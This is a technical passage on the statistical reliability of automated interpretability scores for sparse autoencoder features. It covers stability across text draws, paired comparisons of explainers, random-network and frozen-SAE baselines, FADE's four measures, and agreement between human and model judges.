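Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.03, so a feature's score on one collection barely predicted its score on another.

Detection was the most consistent task overall, although its ICC across draws was poor. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Even a paraphrase, which should not change the score, reordered the features so much that the ICC was about 0.25.

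For simulation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) across draws was about zero. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another slightly less than two random lists would. The lift, which is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance, was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus across draws, compared with 28 and 44 across paraphrases.

Similar explanations can receive different scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute such differences to the texts used for scoring.

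In the variance decomposition of Pythia's simulation scores, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%. The appendix table has 50% and 2% instead, which leads to the same conclusion. For every task, the five factors' shares in that table add up to about 100%. The shares therefore compare the factors only with one another, and leave out both the differences between features and the unexplained remainder.

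### Reasons for caution about these results

Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable under most conditions, but mean simulation scores changed greatly between draws:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

The draws rank in the same order on both models, which would happen by chance one time in 120, so something probably moved the scores of all features together. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of strong texts.

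Such shifts distort the ICC for draws, because van der Ben and colleagues calculated it with a formula that assumes there are none. Liljequist and colleagues advise against that formula when whole measurements shift, and show that it then estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2-\sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2-\sigma_c^2/k}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the shifts, $\sigma_v^2$ the remaining noise and $k$ the number of draws. The result can be negative even when features do differ.

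The published figures allow a rough correction. On Pythia, the variance of the five draw means is 0.057, and the variance between scores within a draw, $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2$, averages 0.072. An ICC of −0.02 implies that $\sigma_r^2$ is about 0.009, so the consistency ICC is 0.009/0.072, or about 0.12. For Apertus it is about 0.04. Both are still very low, in line with the poor overlap of the top tens.

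The small number of texts may explain much of the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues tested detection on ten active and ten inactive texts per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues used a hundred of each. In the experiment with four text collections, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating texts in the Pile sample. For many features, the pool of "100 strongest" texts must therefore have contained far fewer than 100 texts or included some that hardly activated the feature.

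The paper gives the usual token-level definition of the simulation task, but the prompt in its appendix asks for one number per text. A correlation over ten texts has a standard deviation of 0.33 even when the predictions are unrelated to the activations. The simulation scores within each Pythia draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so much of their spread could be this kind of noise. A simulation test that compares predictions on hundreds of tokens could be considerably more reliable.

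Fuzzing scored barely above chance in this setup. Its mean score across draws was about 0.54 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, where guessing gives 0.5. The median in Paulo and colleagues' tests was 0.76. If nearly all features score close to chance, there are few stable differences between them for an ICC to measure. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this version of fuzzing than against fuzzing in general.

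Reliability across text collections can also be low without any fault in the scoring, because a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got explanations about diseases and infections on Wikipedia and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation score was at least 0.69 on all four collections, but another feature could rightly score well on one collection and badly on another. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but point out that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text.

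Their finding that SAE design matters little is less certain than their finding about draws. They describe all the differences between designs on Apertus as small, but the mean detection score was 0.70 for BatchTopK (standard deviation 0.15) and 0.62 for Matryoshka (standard deviation 0.06). That gap is more than half a pooled standard deviation, a medium-sized effect on the scale they use. Comparing three designs with similar scores also cannot show how large a real difference must be to be distinguishable from noise.

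The study covered 100 to 267 features per condition, one layer per model, and one scorer. A scorer can also give different scores to the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models rate the same answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in ratings came from repeated ratings of the same answer. Van der Ben and colleagues did not repeat the scoring with everything else fixed, so they cannot separate this noise from the effects of the texts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, runs each combination three times for this reason.

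### A procedure for comparing two methods

If the two methods are explainers, both can describe the same features, and each feature provides a pair of scores. The comparison then has five steps:

1. Choose features at random before seeing any scores, and give both explainers the same examples.
2. Score both sets of explanations on the same held-out texts with the same scorer and prompt.
3. Repeat this with several draws of texts, using the same draws for both explainers, and compute the ICC and top-$k$ lift across draws.
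4. Average each feature's scores over the draws, then subtract explainer B's average from explainer A's.
5. Compute the mean of these differences and a 95% interval, counting each feature as one observation.

Both methods need to be compared on the same draws. The means for Pythia and Apertus differ by at most 0.07 on any single draw, but Pythia's mean on draw 3 and Apertus's mean on draw 5 differ by 0.65.

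Averaging over $K$ draws makes the score of each feature more reliable. If a single draw has a consistency ICC of $\rho$, the average has

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

With the estimate of 0.12 for simulation on Pythia, five draws would give 0.41. It would take eight draws to reach 0.5 and 22 to reach 0.75. Using more texts in each draw should also help.

Fewer draws may be enough for a summary score, because noise in individual features partly cancels out in a mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a mean score over $n$ test questions, each answered $K$ times. With features in place of questions and draws in place of answers, it is

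$$\text{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a feature's long-run average score and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s score from draw to draw. More draws reduce only the second term, while more features reduce both. The formula assumes the draws affect each feature independently, so it does not cover shifts that move all features together.

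### A worked comparison

Suppose that two explainers describe the same ten features, and that the scores below are averages over five draws.

| Feature | Explainer A | Explainer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
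| 8 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

With $d_i$ for the difference on feature $i$, the standard error of the mean difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.102}{90}} \approx 0.034$$

With ten features, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample, so it runs from −0.03 to 0.13. Explainer A has the higher mean, but because the interval includes zero, these data do not rule out that B is equally good or slightly better.

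Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.10, three times as large. Pairing helps because the two explainers mostly do well and badly on the same features (their scores have a correlation of 0.89), and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging over repeats can make it possible to detect differences between language models several times smaller than those detectable with an unpaired comparison.

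If the mean and spread of the differences stayed the same, about 20 features would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. The researcher would need just under 40 features for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

*Bootstrapping* is another way to get an interval. A program draws ten features at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean difference. It does this thousands of times, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results form the interval. Here the interval is roughly −0.01 to 0.11, slightly too narrow because the sample is so small. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary mean, but it is useful for medians and frequency-weighted means, which have no comparably simple formula for the interval.

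The program must resample whole features, not single texts or draws, because fifty scores from ten features on five draws are not fifty independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of their paraphrases. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

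Resampling features does not account for differences between draws that affect every feature. The researcher should therefore also look at the mean difference on each draw. If it were 0.12, 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 on the five draws, testing more features on the same texts would not settle which explainer is better, and the researcher would need more draws.

Two SAE designs have no matching features, so we cannot pair their scores. The standard error of the difference between the means is then $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, and a bootstrap resamples each SAE's features separately. Both SAEs should still use the same texts, explainer and scorer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares transcoder and SAE features this way, with one pipeline for both. Transcoder features had higher detection and fuzzing scores, and the scores of SAE features were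 more spread out.

Using the same pipeline for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but the pipeline still influences the scores. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores make it difficult to separate how interpretable the features are from how well the explainer and scorer performed. One SAE design could score higher than another because its features suit a particular explainer.

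### Thresholds and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check, which a set of scores passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its top-$k$ lift is at least 2. They recommend varying the draw by default, because it takes the fewest resources to vary and is often the least stable factor. Passing is a minimum condition and doesn't show that the scores measure interpretability.

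The lift threshold is easy to pass by luck when the lists are short. With 239 features, as in the draw experiment on Pythia, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.5, and random lists would share at least one feature about 35% of the time. Averaging the lift over all pairs of draws or using the top 20 or 50 features makes passing by luck less likely.

The ICC threshold suits selecting individual features, but it can be too strict for comparing means, which can be precise even when individual scores are not. The ICC also falls when features really are alike, because there is then little stable variation between them. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough depends on the intended use.

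Van der Ben and colleagues also give a checklist of five items to report. The last column shows what a researcher might write when comparing two explainers.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | The Pile, 10 million tokens, mixed web text |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how they were chosen | 100 per feature, ten from each decile |
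| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one | 5 |
| Explainer | Model and version | Both explainers, with version numbers |
| Stability | ICC, top-$k$ lift or both | Consistency ICC 0.62, top-20 lift 5.1 |

The checklist does not include the scorer, which was the same in all the experiments. Researchers should add the scorer's name, version and prompt, since a reader needs all three to repeat the test.

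## Checking scores against controls, generated text and human judgement

A consistent score can still be misleading. For example, a feature that responds to a single word will score well on every run, even if the network has learned nothing worth explaining.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Another replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.

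For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random, used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score them, and measured fuzzing performance by AUC. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

One control did score close to chance. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests that the scores depend on a word producing similar internal states each time it appears. A random network still does this, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word and the explainer can name it.

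The examples in the paper's appendix fit this account. For each of nine features from random networks, the three strongest texts all activate the feature on the same word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and about 1.4 if it is divided equally among four.

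Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random networks, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also argued, in reply to the paper, that single-token features keep the scores of random networks high because they are the easiest to explain. In a 2023 test quoted in the thread, Anthropic found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but could make little sense of the other features. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores may not reveal what more SAEs learn from a trained network, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

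Average scores can also fail to reveal a poor SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many features as the model's state has dimensions and only four active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the model's state clearly worse than the standard ones, yet their explanations scored about the same.

### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes each feature's activation, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions.

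| Baseline | What is random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The directions | When each feature is active |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | The starting directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the final ones | When each feature is active and, within that limit, its direction |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder weights | The activation threshold and the directions |

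The Soft-Frozen Decoder's mean score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, is the main evidence that random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the score depends only on activations, which come from the encoder, and this baseline's encoder learns freely.

The limit on the directions is also loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's internal state, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a feature much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would.

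The Frozen Encoder is a stricter test of explanation scores because it makes the activation patterns themselves random. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so its mean score could be at most about 0.79, which would require all of those features to score 1 and the rest to score 0.7. The summary score did separate the ordinary SAE from this baseline.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's gap of 0.02 is also close to the size of ordinary noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's interpretability test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.004, so two single runs would need to differ by about 2.78 × √2 × 0.004, or 0.016, to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. Korznikov and colleagues used a different test, with 200 features and a single run, so this threshold is only a rough guide to their results.

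Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, using three random seeds for each. Differences in interpretability score between the variants could not be reliably distinguished from the variation between seeds and training checkpoints. Chanin checked several other SAE metrics against synthetic data with known features, but could not do this for explanation scores, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

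A high mean score still shows that short explanations predict activations better than chance, and it can still rank two explainers that describe the same features. It does not show that the language model learned those features. The baseline to report depends on the claim:

| Claim | Baseline or measurement to report |
|---|---|
| The scorer used the explanations | Scores with shuffled explanations |
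| The features reflect what the language model learned | An SAE trained on the same model with random weights |
| SAE training made the activations easier to explain | The Frozen Encoder |
| SAE training found meaningful directions | The frozen decoders, on a test that uses the directions, such as steering |
| The features respond to more than single words | Token entropy for each feature |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, using several seeds where possible. They also advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall pass or fail.

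### An early test of OpenAI's explanations

Another check is to write new text that fits an explanation and see whether the feature responds. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on one of these sentences, the explanation was too broad. To find explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them.

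Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real explanations did contain information. But they were much less accurate than scores of 0.8 or more would suggest. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

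Huang and colleagues blame OpenAI's top-and-random sampling, whose five random texts seldom include a counterexample. Across the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score correlated at −0.1 with F1. A weak correlation is unsurprising when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1, but it means that choosing only the explanations with the very highest scores would not have raised F1.

The test was harsh in counting any activation above zero, because OpenAI claimed only that these explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the missed activations were probably weak.

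Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict each concept from several neurons with similar explanations. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 of these neurons, but it reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Almost all of that performance therefore came from the classifier, which would have been easy to miss without the random baseline.

### FADE's four measures

These results concern GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in an old model, but newer explanations have similar faults. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose explanations came from a model trained to achieve high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores also responded strongly to unrelated concepts.

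FADE uses four separate measures. A language model writes new texts and rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept in the explanation. FADE discards texts rated 1 because they are ambiguous.

| Measure | What it compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts written from the explanation and on random texts | The explanation is too imprecise to produce activating text |
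| Responsiveness | Activations on natural texts with and without the concept | The feature is not reliably stronger when the concept is present |
| Purity | The same natural texts, scored by AUPRC | Other concepts also produce strong activations |
| Faithfulness | The model's output with the feature strengthened, reversed or switched off | Changing the feature does not make the concept more common |

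Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|. Because of the absolute value, an AUC of 0.2 gives the same score as an AUC of 0.8, so an explanation can score well by describing text on which the feature is unusually weak. This suits neurons that represent a concept by a negative value, but anyone using the measure should check the sign of 2 × AUC − 1. Ties must count as half, as in an ordinary AUC, because if they counted as zero, a feature that was never active on the test text would get a perfect score.

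Faithfulness depends on $R_j$, the share of the model's continuations that contain the concept when the feature's activation is multiplied by factor $j$, and on $R_0$, the share when the activation is set to zero:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max_j R_j - R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature switched off and in 28% with the most effective factor, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2. Because the formula uses the best result from several factors, random variation tends to raise the score. A feature that suppresses a concept also gets no credit.

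Comparing the four measures can locate a fault that a single score would hide. One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is only "belt". Clarity is low because new sentences about belts don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it contain the word. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers clarity and purity.

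The averages below are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The first three rows use explanations from Puri and colleagues' own pipeline.

| Features and explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's explanations | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

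When the explanations come from the same pipeline, neurons score higher than the smaller SAE's features on clarity but lower on the other three measures. A study that reported only one measure could therefore favour either neurons or SAE features. The larger SAE scores lower than the smaller one on all four measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features divide concepts so finely that the explainer has difficulty describing them. They refined their prompts using FADE, which probably gave their explanations an advantage over Neuronpedia's.

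Explanations based on the words that a feature promotes in the output had the highest faithfulness of the methods tested, at 0.29, compared with 0.21 for explanations from Puri and colleagues' pipeline. The output-based explanations scored lower on clarity, at 0.38 compared with 0.57, because they use no information about what activates the feature. *Semantic Regexes (2025)*, which describes features in a structured language instead of free prose, has since adopted the same four measures.

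### Whether the feature or the explanation is at fault

When text written from an explanation fails to activate a feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some of the texts that fit its apparent meaning. To separate these possibilities, Tian and colleagues left out the explanation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, including the ten strongest available, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. Adding an explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

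Sensitivity is roughly the precision that a perfectly worded explanation would have on such texts. A standard test can miss low sensitivity because its inactive passages are random and rarely resemble the active ones. In the largest SAE examined closely, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the SAEBench interpretability score.

Of that SAE's 1,347 high-scoring features, 82 activated on at most five of the ten new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most two. Chance explains little of this low sensitivity. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of that size, around ten would activate on five texts or fewer, and almost none on two or fewer. This calculation treats the ten texts as independent, although they all came from one request.

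One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive because a narrower one is active instead. A feature for mathematics might not activate on a passage about algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature. The explanation "mathematics" would then fit the feature's examples but wrongly predict that the feature is active on the algebra passage.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether some generated texts had failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble its activating examples. Human raters compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated".

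Some features had high sensitivity but a low interpretability score. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, and Tian and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

### How far people and models agree

Paulo and Belrose define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, even without putting the pattern into words. In their *intruder detection* task, a person or model sees five excerpts with some tokens marked and must pick the odd one out. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates a different feature instead. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

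The two authors did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy across features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that of the human raters. This is strong agreement for single features, especially as the human scores were noisy. With 15 trials, a human accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But people usually found a feature more interpretable than Claude did, so the model is better at ranking features than at estimating how many a person would understand.

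Agreement depended on which model did the judging. The 2025 version of the study compared several on 56 features:

| Evaluator | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Small embedding model, on a related task | 0.48 |

On a smaller set of 40 features, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between the two human raters. Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. Each person saw only three to five trials per feature, so these figures are rough. The two raters also designed the test, so they may agree more than two strangers would.

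These correlations support using a strong model in place of a person for intruder detection. They do not validate detection, fuzzing or simulation scores, which also depend on a written explanation. Human agreement also does not replace the random-network control, because a person would easily spot the intruder among four excerpts containing "trainers", even though that feature came from a network that had learned nothing.

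The 2026 human evidence on written explanations is mostly about averages. In the paired-choice test by He and colleagues, people did best with SAEExplainer's explanations, then Claude's, then Neuronpedia's. The three explainers ranked in the same order on the automated test with generated sentences. Three methods would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and matching averages do not show that the human and automated results agree for any particular feature.
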